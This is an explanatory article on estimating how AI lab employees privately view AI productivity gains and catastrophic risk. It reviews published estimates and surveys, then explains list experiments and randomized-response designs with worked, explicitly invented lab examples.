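Kwa estimated the rise in output from Anthropic's code figures instead of asking for opinions. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered his estimate to about 2.5 because some of the new code is padded or barely useful. Other people at METR disagree with his assumptions.

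| Estimate | Based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff judging their own output | 4× |
| METR's survey, speed | 349 technical workers judging their own work | 3× |
| METR's survey, value | The same 349 people | 1.4–2× |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Volume of code at Anthropic | about 2.5× |
| Redwood Research | Its own guess about Anthropic | about 1.55× |

*The rows measure somewhat different things, so part of the spread comes from definitions.*

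Developers may not overestimate AI as badly as they did in early 2025. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with newer tools, 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they kept some tasks out of it because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably understated the gain. The 40-point error of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how far to discount what people say today, and nobody has a reliable newer figure.

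Redwood and METR both suggested changing who is asked. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the definitions than from an unbiased sample. METR recommended asking managers, or staff who study productivity. Both suggestions make sense when the aim is to learn how much AI helps. Estimating what share of employees hold a view requires an unbiased sample, including employees who have never thought about it.

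### An evaluator inside the company

By autumn METR had much better access. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to go public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR spent 11 weeks on the work, from August to October. It examined the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

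The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This time the team relied mainly on an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent range 1.5 to 2.8), and used staff opinion only as a supplement. But the interviews could cover matters that test scores don't. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but that researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

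An interviewer can ask what someone meant by "twice as productive" and ask everyone the same follow-up question, but the employee loses all deniability. Fifteen interviews are also too few to estimate how common a view is. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny notes that one team member had discussed a job there and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

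The public has to take much of the result on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and it would apply to much of what a well-placed researcher might tell an interviewer.

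METR's access also allowed a rare comparison between what a lab tells the public and what it writes privately. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two but acknowledged that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The two versions don't contradict each other, but the public one would have left readers more confident that the company was below its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models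 was low, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### An anonymous survey by outsiders

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has approached staff at six labs without going through their employers. It developed its survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI asks what concerns employees are aware of, what stops people from raising them, how companies evaluate those concerns and which channels exist for reporting them. Respondents are anonymous, but they don't have deniability because the questions are direct.

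AIWI has anticipated several worries that might distort employees' answers. It tells them to use a personal device and a private network, and every question is optional, including the one about which company they work for. It also promises not to compare or rank companies, so that nobody can use their answers to make one employer look better or worse than another. That promise is a sensible way to discourage employees from shading their answers to protect the value of their shares, although they might still worry about a damaging figure for the whole industry.

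To confirm that respondents work at a lab, AIWI controls who receives the survey link, monitors "metadata on survey completion" and looks for inconsistent ways of moving through the form. But the web page that describes these checks also promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean that it records how long someone spends on each page but not their internet address, which would be a reasonable compromise. A security engineer at a frontier lab would still notice the contradiction, and she might close the page or soften her answers.

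AIWI also includes seemingly trivial questions that only someone inside a particular organisation should be able to answer. These may well catch impostors, but if the right answers differ between labs, a respondent's answers also reveal where she works, even if she skipped the question about her employer. To hide her employer, she would have to leave the trivia blank too, which would make her look like an impostor.

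Without these checks, false responses could distort the results. Suppose 100 people complete a survey, but ten are campaigners posing as employees, and all ten say their company ignored a safety concern. If 20 of the 90 real employees say the same, the true figure for employees who responded is 22 per cent, but the published figure is 30 per cent.

Verifying every respondent's identity would not make the respondents typical. AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection, so an employee who raised a concern without result has more reason to spend 15 minutes on its form than a colleague who has never had a concern. AIWI has said it will publish a report and use the findings to guide its own work. The data could be valuable for learning what kinds of obstacles employees meet, but would be much less reliable for estimating how many employees meet them.

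### The 82 per cent figure

In October 2026, Movchan Agency announced on its blog that 82 per cent of the people building AI had stayed silent about safety concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) gives the figure in its headline and key points without a sample size or a definition of an AI worker.

Both omissions matter. An "AI worker" could be someone who trains models at OpenAI, adds a chatbot to a bank's website, or labels images for an hourly wage. Because the sample is undisclosed, readers can't tell whether the survey reached any employees of a frontier lab. They also can't tell whether Movchan drew names at random or invited replies from people who already had complaints.

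The question was broader than the headline. Respondents said whether they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82 per cent would therefore include an engineer who noticed that a sales slide overstated a product's accuracy but kept quiet because embarrassing the presenter felt risky, as well as someone who believed that a model was dangerous and said nothing. If 75 of every 100 respondents had only ever kept quiet about accuracy or capability, and seven about safety, the headline figure would still be 82. The real split can't be worked out from the survey.

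The figure also includes everyone who has held back a criticism even once. Of the respondents, 54 per cent said they had done so more than once, which leaves 28 per cent who had done so a single time. Over a few years of weekly meetings, most people in any industry have probably held back a criticism at least once. To interpret the figure, a researcher would want to put the same question to people in other professions, such as nurses or civil engineers.

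Asked in a follow-up question why they had stayed silent, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. If those percentages refer only to the people who had stayed silent, about a third of all respondents had each fear. Lab employees face the same risks, so the survey is some evidence that these fears exist beyond a few famous cases, though it doesn't show how common they are inside the labs.

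Mousicos also reports that 72 per cent would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability. By contrast, only about a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, even though its request was much more modest. The samples, the wording and the consequences of answering all differ, and any one of these differences could produce a gap of that size, so the gap does not by itself show that people admit support for a pause to pollsters but hide it from their colleagues.

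### Comparing industry with academia

Surveys of AI researchers in general are far larger than surveys of lab employees. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. University College London has surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Surveys like these include people from both universities and companies, so an easy test for sensitivity bias could be to check whether people in industry, who have more to lose, report less worry than academics.

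The test doesn't work, because a difference in answers has two components:

reported gap = true gap + difference in bias

Suppose 35 per cent of industry researchers and 45 per cent of academics say the risk is above 10 per cent. This 10-point gap could arise in at least three ways. The groups may hold the same views, with a tenth of all industry researchers hiding theirs. Everyone may be answering honestly, with industry researchers less worried than academics. Or the share who believe the risk is that high may be five points larger in industry, with fear lowering the reported share by 15 points.

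The true gap is probably not zero. People who think AI is likely to be catastrophic may refuse to work on it, or may join a lab to make it safer. Lab staff see unreleased models and internal tests, which could make them either more or less worried than academics. Some, like Carl, come to believe the reassuring arguments after they join. Academics are not a neutral comparison group either, since many of them depend on grants or computing power from AI companies or hope to work for one. "Industry" also covers thousands of firms, most of which are not involved with frontier models.

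Comparing two groups of different kinds of people can't show whether their answers differ because of fear or honest disagreement. It would be better to randomly split one lab's employees in half, ask everyone about the same belief, and give only one half a way to hide their individual answers.

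## How does a list experiment hide an individual's answer?

A list experiment hides each employee's answer by asking only for a count. Everyone reads a list of statements and reports how many are true, not which ones. A random half of the employees see only harmless statements, called control items. The other half see the same statements plus the sensitive one. If the second group reports higher counts on average, the extra statement should account for the difference.

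Raghavarao and Federer proposed an ancestor of this design, the block total response technique, in 1979, borrowing from the design of experiments (Nandy, 2020). Groups of respondents received different, overlapping blocks of questions and gave only a total for each block. A statistician then used the totals to estimate how common the sensitive trait was. *Refinements of Block Total Response Technique* (Sinha, 2017) mentions a precursor from 1974. J. D. Miller's 1984 doctoral dissertation on surveying deviant behaviour used a simpler version with paired lists, which became known as the item count technique. Droitcour, Caspar and colleagues reviewed the method in 1991 in *The item count technique as a method of indirect questioning*. Political scientists ran their first list experiment, on racial prejudice, the same year, according to *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai,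 2012).

### One belief among five statements

Suppose 400 employees of one lab take part. The survey software randomly picks 200 of them and asks how many of these statements are true:

- I cooked a meal at home last week.
- I play a musical instrument.
- I do my best thinking before noon.
- I do my best thinking after eight in the evening.

The other 200 get a longer list, with the same four statements and one more:

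- I put the chance that systems like ours cause a global catastrophe above 10 per cent.

Anna, who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, is in the second group. She cooked last week and thinks best at night but doesn't play an instrument, so her honest count is three, including the statement about catastrophe. If her manager finds the form, he can't tell whether she reached three because of her view on catastrophe or because she plays an instrument.

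The results might look like this:

| Count reported | Short list (200 people) | Long list (200 people) | Believers among those on the long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | 115 | 91 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 61 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | not possible | 1 | 1 |
| Mean or total | 1.90 | 2.25 | 70 |

*Invented figures. The researcher can estimate the last column from the other two, but cannot see who the believers are.*

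The estimate is the difference between the two means:

estimated share = mean count on the long list − mean count on the short list = 2.25 − 1.90 = 0.35

The 200 people with the short list reported 380 true statements in total, and the 200 with the long list, which added the sensitive statement, reported 450. The difference suggests that about 70 of the 200 people with the long list hold the belief, so the estimate for the whole staff is about 35 per cent. This estimate is much less precise than one from asking all 400 directly, partly because half of them never saw the sensitive statement.

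### Three assumptions

The difference between the means equals the true share, apart from chance, only if three things hold.

Employees have to be split between the two lists at random. If the research teams got the long list and the sales teams got the short one, the gap of 0.35 might exist only because researchers cook more.

Adding the sensitive statement must not change how many control items people count. Blair and Imai call this the assumption of no design effect. Answers about the control items can be false as long as they would be the same on either list, so someone who falsely claims to cook doesn't bias the estimate. "The public worries too much about AI" would be a bad control item, since an employee might accept it on the short list but reject it after reading about a global catastrophe. If one person in ten did this, the estimate would fall from 35 per cent to 25. Blair and Imai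 recommend unambiguous control items on which people have firm views.

Finally, people have to count the sensitive statement truthfully, which Blair and Imai call the "no liars" assumption. Researchers have the most reason to doubt this assumption, because they chose the method expecting people to lie if asked directly.

Control items are hard to choose for a lab. A statement about catastrophe stands out next to ones about cooking and the piano, which might make people wary. It would be less conspicuous among facts about work, such as "I have published a paper this year", but an employer could look those up. A manager who knows Anna's answers to all four control items can subtract them from her count to learn what she believes.

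### Counts that give people away

Anyone who reports a count of five on the long list has agreed with every item, including the sensitive one. A count of zero reveals that the person does not hold the sensitive belief, which could be uncomfortable on a safety team where everyone is expected to worry.

An employee whose honest count is five on a five-item list might report four, because five would reveal that they hold the sensitive belief. This is known as a ceiling effect. A floor effect can arise when the control items are true of hardly anyone. Even a count of one then looks like an admission, so someone who holds the belief may report zero. Both effects make the estimate too low. If a safety researcher is embarrassed to report zero and says one instead, that makes the estimate too high.

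The 1991 survey ran a serious risk of ceiling effects. It asked white Americans how many things on a list made them angry or upset. The short list had three control items: a higher petrol tax, million-dollar salaries for athletes and pollution by large corporations. Nearly 40 per cent of the people given that list were upset by all three. One of the long lists added black leaders asking for affirmative action, so many respondents could admit to anger about it only by answering "four", which would reveal that anger.

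Blair and Imai derive limits on the share of believers, given that people at the two extremes could be hiding their answers. For the published counts, the lower limit is the ordinary estimate of 49.5 per cent. The upper limit is about 66 per cent, and it counts as a believer everyone who would have reported none or all of the control items. The range for the invented lab is only 35 to 37 per cent, because seven of the 200 people with the short list reported zero or four.

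The lab does better because its control items roughly follow a recipe described in *A Scent of Strategy* (Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona, 2024): one statement that is true of most people, one that is true of few, and two that exclude each other. Suppose that 80 per cent of staff cook, 20 per cent play an instrument, 50 per cent think best in the morning and 40 per cent in the evening. Few people think best at both times. If only 5 per cent accept both statements, about 1 per cent of staff would accept all four control items and about 2.5 per cent would accept none. If the morning and evening statements were unrelated, a fifth of staff would accept both, and those shares would rise to about 3 and 5 per cent.

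This negative correlation also makes the difference between the means more precise. Someone who counts the morning statement usually doesn't count the evening one, so most people's totals are near two, and the variance of the counts on the short list drops from about 0.8 to 0.5.

But a researcher can take this too far. If nobody could agree with both the morning and evening statements, nobody could agree with all four control items, so a count of four on the long list would reveal agreement with the sensitive item, just as a count of five normally does. And if every employee agreed with exactly two control items, those items would add no noise, but a count of three would reveal agreement with the sensitive item.

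Even the list in the example protects some people poorly. A manager who guessed that a given employee was a believer would be right 35% of the time (70 in 200) before seeing any forms. He would be right about 66% of the time (40 in 61) if he saw that her count was three, and about 92% of the time (11 in 12) if it was four. He still couldn't prove anything, but that may not reassure an employee who fears a private warning from her manager more than a court case.

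### Counts that are too low

A list can also frustrate people who have nothing to hide. An employee who thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense can say so when asked directly, but on a list she can only give a number, and a truthful answer of three might make her look as if she believes it.

Rinken and colleagues think this happened in a web survey of 1,965 Spanish citizens in 2020. They asked how many groups on a list people felt antipathy towards. Everyone's list included labour unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and half the respondents also saw "immigrants". The mean count was 2.183 without immigrants on the list and 2.308 with them, which implies that about 12 per cent felt antipathy towards immigrants. A direct question had given 16 per cent.

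Among left-wing respondents, however, the mean was lower on the longer list, so the estimate was minus 11 per cent. If everyone counts truthfully, only chance can produce a negative estimate. Rinken and colleagues suggest that some of these respondents lowered their counts by more than one to make sure that nobody could associate them with hostility to immigrants. Chance could also explain the result, which was statistically significant only at the lenient 90 per cent level. But employees on a product team that looks down on "doomers" could easily lower their counts in the same way, and those on a safety team might inflate theirs.

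### Looking for impossible answers

Some violations of the assumptions show up in the data, because adding a statement to a list can only raise a truthful count by one or leave it unchanged.

In the invented lab, 51 people with the short list reported zero or one, compared with 35 people with the long list. The 16 missing people must be believers who had one true control item and whose count rose from one to two when the catastrophe statement was added. Repeating the subtraction at each count produces the last column of the table. If 60 people with the long list had reported zero or one, the subtraction would give minus nine believers, which is impossible, so the result would have to come from chance or a design effect.

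Blair and Imai's test calculates whether chance could plausibly explain a negative estimate. They tried it on two long lists from the 1991 survey. When the added item was a black family moving in next door, the estimated share of people upset by that and nothing else was minus 1.7 per cent. The p-value was 0.022, just under the threshold of 0.025, so chance was an unlikely explanation. The threshold is half the usual 0.05 because the test makes two comparisons. For affirmative action, the estimate was minus 0.2 per cent and the p-value was 0.394, so chance could plausibly explain the result.

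Passing the test is only weak evidence that there is no design effect. The test can miss an effect that raises some people's counts and lowers others', and it is poor at detecting any effect when about half the respondents hold the sensitive view. In Blair and Imai's simulations, a larger sample did not help where the test had no power. The Spanish survey passed the test even though its estimate for the left was negative.

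### A second list

With a double list, everyone sees the sensitive statement once. The researcher writes two sets of control items, A and B, and shows both to all staff. Half the staff see the catastrophe statement added to A and the other half see it added to B, so each half serves as the comparison group for the other.

This produces two estimates, say 37 per cent from A and 33 per cent from B, which the researcher averages. If they were 37 and 5 per cent, she would suspect a problem with one of the sets.

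The double list can also cancel some of the noise. Take each person's count on A and subtract her count on B. If *p* is the share of believers, the average result is:

- A − B + *p* for the half who saw the catastrophe statement with A
- A − B − *p* for the half who saw it with B.

The gap between the two halves is 2*p*, so the estimate of *p* is half the gap. The only noise from the control items is the variation in A − B. If people with a high count on A also tend to have a high count on B, most of that variation disappears. A researcher therefore wants two lists that are similar overall, each containing statements that the same person is unlikely to agree with together.

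The drawback is that each person answers two lists. An engineer who reads about a global catastrophe on one list may guess why the other is so bland, and become more careful about what she reports.

### Who holds the belief

The difference between the means gives one figure for the whole company. A researcher could compare teams by calculating it for each one, but the groups soon become too small. Blair and Imai set out regression methods that use everyone's answers at once.

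In one of them, nonlinear least squares, the researcher first uses the people with the short list to predict how many control items are true of someone with a given team, seniority and year of joining. She then subtracts this prediction from the count of each person with the long list. If a product engineer has a predicted count of 1.8 and reports three, she can infer almost nothing about him from the remainder of 1.2. But if the remainders for product engineers average 0.2, about 20 per cent of them hold the belief.

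The other main method, maximum likelihood, uses the number of people who gave each count, not just the averages. It treats people who answered zero on the long list as known non-believers and those who answered five as known believers. This makes it more precise if its assumptions are right.

Regression can also show who hides their views if the researcher asks the sensitive question directly as well. Blair and Imai describe asking it of people with the short list after they have given their count, because people with the long list have already seen the sensitive statement. Using data from a 1994 survey, they estimated that Americans without a college education concealed their anger over affirmative action more than graduates did, by at least 44 percentage points among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. An earlier analysis had emphasised concealment by liberals.

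At a lab, the same approach might detect opposite biases in the safety and product teams that cancel out in the company-wide figure. But it only works if both teams answer the list honestly. If product engineers hide their worry there too, the comparison will make them look more candid than they are.

### Careless counting

Some people give a wrong count without meaning to hide anything, because they rush, misread the instructions or pick a number at random. Ahlquist (2017) shows in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators* that these mistakes often don't cancel out between the two groups, because the longer list offers a higher number to pick.

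With four statements, random answers run from zero to four and average 2. With five they average 2.5. Careless respondents therefore add half a point to the difference between the means, whatever they believe. If a share *e* of the staff answer at random:

estimate = (1 − *e*) × true share + *e* × 0.5

Suppose one in ten respondents carelessly pick a number at random. If the sensitive statement is true of 35 per cent of respondents, the estimate is 36.5 per cent, which is a small error. But if the statement is "In the past year I saw my company skip a safety test that its own policy required", and it is true of 2 per cent, the estimate is 6.8 per cent. More than two-thirds of that estimate would come from careless answers.

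People who claim every statement on the list distort the result even more, because each of them adds a full point. Ahlquist examines a 2013 survey in which he, Mayer and Jackman asked 3,000 Americans about rare and common experiences. On one long list, 2.4 per cent of respondents claimed all five items, which would mean that within a single year they had served on a jury, faced a tax audit, had a flight cancelled, received telemarketing calls and been abducted by aliens. About a quarter of these respondents also claimed every item on a list about voter fraud. In an earlier survey, most people who claimed every item had apparently been rushing to finish.

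The simple difference between the means still gave a rate of alien abduction close to zero. The maximum likelihood estimate was far higher because it counted everyone who answered five as an abductee. For texting while driving, which is common, both methods gave similar figures that agreed with earlier surveys.

Careful list design makes this problem worse for maximum likelihood. The better the control items keep honest people from answering zero or five, the larger the share of careless answers among the zeros and fives that remain, and maximum likelihood depends heavily on those few answers. In Ahlquist's simulations, maximum likelihood could become unstable on well-designed lists even when nobody made mistakes.

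In response, Blair, Chou and Imai showed in *List Experiments with Measurement Error* (2019) that nonlinear least squares is much less sensitive to careless answers than maximum likelihood. They proposed a test that compares the two estimates, where a large gap suggests that the model behind maximum likelihood is wrong. Ahlquist had doubted that such a comparison would be useful, because maximum likelihood can give the wrong margin of error as well as the wrong share of people holding the sensitive view. Blair, Chou and Imai also built versions of the maximum likelihood model that estimate what share of respondents answer at random or claim every item on the list, and correct for them. For a survey of one lab, it is probably safer to report the simple difference in means as the main result and use regression only to compare groups.

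Researchers can also make the lists equally long by adding a placebo, a harmless statement that is false for everyone, to the short list. Both lists in the lab example would then have five statements, and random answers would average 2.5 on each. Careless respondents would no longer inflate the estimate for the skipped test, which would fall from 6.8 per cent to 1.8. The placebo would also stop people who claim every statement from inflating it.

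A placebo can also show whether lengthening the list changes the count by itself. The researcher gives a third group the control items plus the placebo, and checks whether their mean count matches that of the group given only the control items. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, ran this check on AI models and found that adding "The Sun rises in the West" did not raise their counts. With human respondents, a third group leaves fewer people for the other two, and a small lab may not have enough employees for all three. The placebo also has to be believable. "I have walked on the Moon" can safely be assumed false for everyone at the company, but an engineer who reads it may conclude that the survey is a joke or a trick, and answer differently as a result.

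## How does randomized response hide an individual's answer?

In randomized response, the respondent uses a device whose odds the researcher knows, such as a die or spinner, to determine which question she answers, or whether she answers truthfully at all. Only she sees the outcome, so her "yes" may mean that the sensitive statement is true of her, or it may mean nothing. Among several hundred people, the number of meaningless answers is fairly predictable, so the researcher can subtract them. Everyone in the sample can be shown the sensitive statement, whereas half the people in a list experiment never see it.

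### Warner's spinner

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), reasoned that people would be more willing to cooperate if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. In his design, the interviewee spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. The spinner points to group A with probability *p* and to group B otherwise. The interviewee says only whether it points to their own group.

For a lab survey, the two groups could be two opposite statements:

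- I put the chance that systems like ours cause a global catastrophe above 10 per cent.
- I put that chance at 10 per cent or lower.

Suppose the spinner picks the first statement with probability 0.8. Anna, who privately puts the chance at 25 per cent, says "yes" to the first statement and "no" to the second. Her manager could overhear her answer without learning which statement it was about.

"Yes" answers come from believers who get the first statement and non-believers who get the second. If *t* is the true share of believers:

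share saying yes = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives the estimate:

*t* = (share saying yes + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If 180 of 600 employees (30 per cent) are believers, then on average 144 of them get the first statement and say yes, and 84 of the 420 non-believers get the second and say yes. That makes 228 yeses, or 38 per cent, so the estimated share of believers is (0.38 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.30.

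Warner saw *p* as the way the two sides share the burden of cooperating. At *p* = 1 the question is an ordinary direct one, so the interviewee bears the whole burden. At *p* = ½ a believer and a non-believer are equally likely to say yes, so the answers contain no information and the formula divides by zero. As *p* moves from 1 toward ½, respondents get more privacy, but the researcher needs more of them.

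Warner also suggested a version in which the spinner points to "true" or "false" and the interviewee makes a true or false statement about herself to match. The mathematics is identical, but some people may object to lying on instruction. Warner left it to experiments to determine which version would get more cooperation. Fifty years later, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found many refinements of the method but "surprisingly few applications".

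### A die that sometimes answers for you

Warner's method uses a statement and its opposite, which can easily confuse respondents. Forced response needs only one statement. Each employee privately rolls a die. She says "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and answers truthfully on any other number.

share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × *t*

*t* = (share saying yes − 1/6) / (4/6)

Of the same 600 employees, about 100 roll a one and say yes whatever they believe. Another 400 have to tell the truth, and 120 of them say yes. The researcher counts 220 yeses, subtracts the 100 that the die produced, and divides the remaining 120 by 400 to get 30 per cent.

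Some people dislike being told to say "yes" when the true answer is "no". In the unrelated-question design, which Greenberg and colleagues published in 1969, the device sends them to a harmless question instead. An employee who rolls a one or a six might answer whether her mother's birthday falls in the first half of the year. About half the people who get that question will say yes, so the expected total is again 220 and the arithmetic doesn't change. In general, if a share *u* of people would say yes to the harmless question:

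*t* = (share saying yes − (1 − *p*) × *u*) / *p*

Here *p* is the chance of getting the sensitive question, and *u* is the answer rate for the other question. A researcher who doesn't know *u* needs two separate samples to estimate it, as De Schrijver (2012) explains in *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics*. Most researchers would therefore choose a question with a known answer rate.

### Two answers compared

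The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang introduced in 2008, needs no die. The employee reads two statements together:

- My mother's birthday is in January, February or March.
- I put the chance that systems like ours cause a global catastrophe above 10 per cent.

She reports only whether her answers to the two statements are the same (both true or both false) or different. About a quarter of people have a mother with a birthday in those months. Her own birthday would be a poor choice, since her employer has it on file and could work out her answer to the other statement.

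Among the 180 believers, the 45 whose mothers were born in those months say "same" and the other 135 say "different". Among the 420 non-believers, the 105 whose mothers were born in those months say "different" and the other 315 say "same". The researcher counts 360 "same" answers, or 60 per cent. Warner's formula, with *p* = 0.25, gives the correct share of believers here too: (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1) = 0.30.

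A survey with several sensitive items needs several harmless statements, and researchers can run out of them. De Schrijver warns that respondents who have to give many personal details may start to think someone could identify them. Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann (2016), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, based their harmless statements on whether parents' birthdays fell in different parts of the year or month, and on the last digits of parents' phone numbers.

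### How much one answer gives away

Suppose Anna's manager sees that she said "yes" in the die version. A believer says yes with probability 5/6, because only a roll of six makes her say no. A non-believer says yes only on a roll of one, with probability 1/6. A believer is therefore five times as likely to say yes as a non-believer, and this ratio measures how much a yes reveals about Anna's belief.

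The manager's new odds are his starting odds multiplied by the ratio. If he knows that 30 per cent of staff are believers, the odds that Anna is one start at 30 to 70. Multiplying by the ratio of 5 makes them 150 to 70, which is a probability of 150/220, or 68 per cent.

| Design | Chance of the more revealing answer from a believer | The same from a non-believer | Ratio | Manager's belief after it (30% before) | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
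|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 5/6 ("yes") | 1/6 | 5 | 68% | 1.61 |
| Warner, *p* = 0.8 | 0.8 ("yes") | 0.2 | 4 | 63% | 1.39 |
| Crosswise, 0.25 | 0.75 ("different") | 0.25 | 3 | 56% | 1.10 |

The opposite answer lowers the manager's belief to about 8, 10 and 13 per cent respectively. In the crosswise model, a believer says "same" with probability 0.25 and a non-believer with probability 0.75, so the ratio for "same" is one-third.

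The crosswise model is the most private design in this example only because of the odds used. The die gives exactly the same chances of a yes as a Warner spinner with *p* = 5/6, and the birthday version is equivalent to *p* = 0.75. With a harmless statement that is true of one person in six, the crosswise model would also have a ratio of five. Comparing the precision of two designs means little unless both protect people equally. Statisticians have studied the trade-off between privacy and precision since 1976, according to *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013), and Nayak and Adeshiyan (2007) built a common framework for comparing designs fairly.

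The same ratio can lead to quite different levels of suspicion, depending on how many people could truthfully say yes. On a safety team where 60 per cent are believers, a "yes" with the die would raise the manager's estimate that an employee is a believer from 60 per cent to 88. If the statement is that the employee saw her company skip a required safety test, and only 2 per cent of staff did, a "yes" raises his suspicion to just 9 per cent, because most yeses would come from the die. This is reassuring for the few real witnesses, but almost everyone who says yes is accepting a little suspicion for something they never saw.

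Computer scientists use the ratio in a standard called local differential privacy. A procedure meets the standard with parameter ε if no answer is more than e^ε times as likely from one kind of person as from another. For the designs in the table, ε is the logarithm in the last column, and a smaller ε means more privacy. "Local" means that the answer is randomized before the respondent gives it, so she doesn't have to trust whoever stores the data. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) treats Warner's spinner as one case of a general table of probabilities, with a row for each true state and a column for each answer.

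The standard applies to every possible answer, so it exposes weaknesses that a single ratio can miss. In one popular version of forced response, people flip a coin, answer truthfully on heads and say "yes" on tails. The ratio for a "yes" is only two. But nobody with the trait should ever say "no", so a "no" proves that the person doesn't have it, and the design has no finite ε. A safety researcher who isn't worried about catastrophe would have no cover after answering "no". List experiments have the same weakness, since a count of zero or five reveals the person's answer to the sensitive item. In the invented list of the previous section, even a count of four was about 20 times as likely from a believer as from anyone else.

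The unrelated-question design can also fail to protect people if the harmless question is badly chosen. De Schrijver describes two dice that send people to the sensitive question three times in four, and gives "Are you born in August?" as an example of a harmless question with a known share of yeses, about 8.5 per cent. Used together, they would produce a ratio of about 36, because hardly anyone without the trait would say yes. If Anna said yes, her manager could then be 94 per cent sure that she has the trait.

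Asking the same question again also reduces privacy. If Anna answers it in two annual surveys, with a fresh roll each time, two yeses have a combined ratio of 25 and raise the manager's estimate from 30 per cent to about 91. Splitting a question into bands has a similar effect. Warner proposed estimating incomes in five classes with five randomized questions, one per class. The same method could work for five ranges of catastrophe risk, which would separate people who say 11 per cent from people who say 60. With *p* = 0.8, though, the five answers together could favour one range over another by as much as 16 to 1.

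### People who ignore the die

Under forced response, an obvious way for people to protect themselves is to say "no" whatever the die shows. People with nothing to hide may do this too. De Schrijver gives the example of a marketer who has never fixed prices, rolls a forced "yes" to a question about price fixing, and says "no" because a "yes" would feel like a false confession.

Suppose one in ten believers and one in ten non-believers always say no. With the die, the yes share for the catastrophe statement falls from 36.7 to 33 per cent, and the estimate falls from 30 to 24.5 per cent. For the skipped test, which 2 per cent of staff saw, the estimate becomes minus 0.7 per cent because there are fewer yeses than the die alone should have produced.

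Höglinger and colleagues got negative estimates from real respondents. In 2011 they surveyed students at two Swiss universities about cheating and analysed answers from 6,037, each randomly assigned to direct questions or to one of five randomized designs. Two of the designs used forced response, with five questions each, and three of the ten resulting estimates were negative and significantly lower than those from direct questions. The lowest put the share of students who had handed in someone else's paper as their own at minus 4 per cent. Höglinger and colleagues suspect that many students said "no" when the device told them to say "yes". Coutts and Jann had the same problem when they tried several forced-response designs in an earlier experiment, reported in a paper also titled *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*.

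Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, found a way to estimate how many people ignore the device and say no. They split the sample at random into two halves and give each half different odds of being told to say yes. The change in odds affects only the answers of honest people without the trait. Honest people with the trait say yes either way, and those who ignore the device say no either way.

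Clark and Desharnais simulated a survey of 1,000 people. In one half the device forced a "yes" three times in four, and 69.2 per cent said yes. In the other half it forced a "yes" one time in four, and 25.4 per cent said yes. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The forced share differs by 50 points between the halves and the yeses by 43.8 points, so honest people without the trait make up 43.8/50, or 87.6 per cent of the sample.
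- In the second half a quarter of these people, 21.9 per cent of the sample, say yes because the device tells them to. The remaining yeses, 3.5 per cent, come from honest people with the trait.
- That leaves 8.9 per cent who ignored the device. The true figure in the simulation was 9.9 per cent.

Nobody can tell how many of the 8.9 per cent who disobeyed have the trait, so the true prevalence could lie anywhere between 3.5 and 12.4 per cent, even before allowing for chance. Clark and Desharnais considered data this contaminated unusable, and thought the method's main benefit was discovering the problem. The method needs large samples. With these odds, a sample of 1,000 would detect a 10 per cent rate of disobedience more than nine times in ten, but even a sample of 100,000 would miss a 1 per cent rate about one time in ten.

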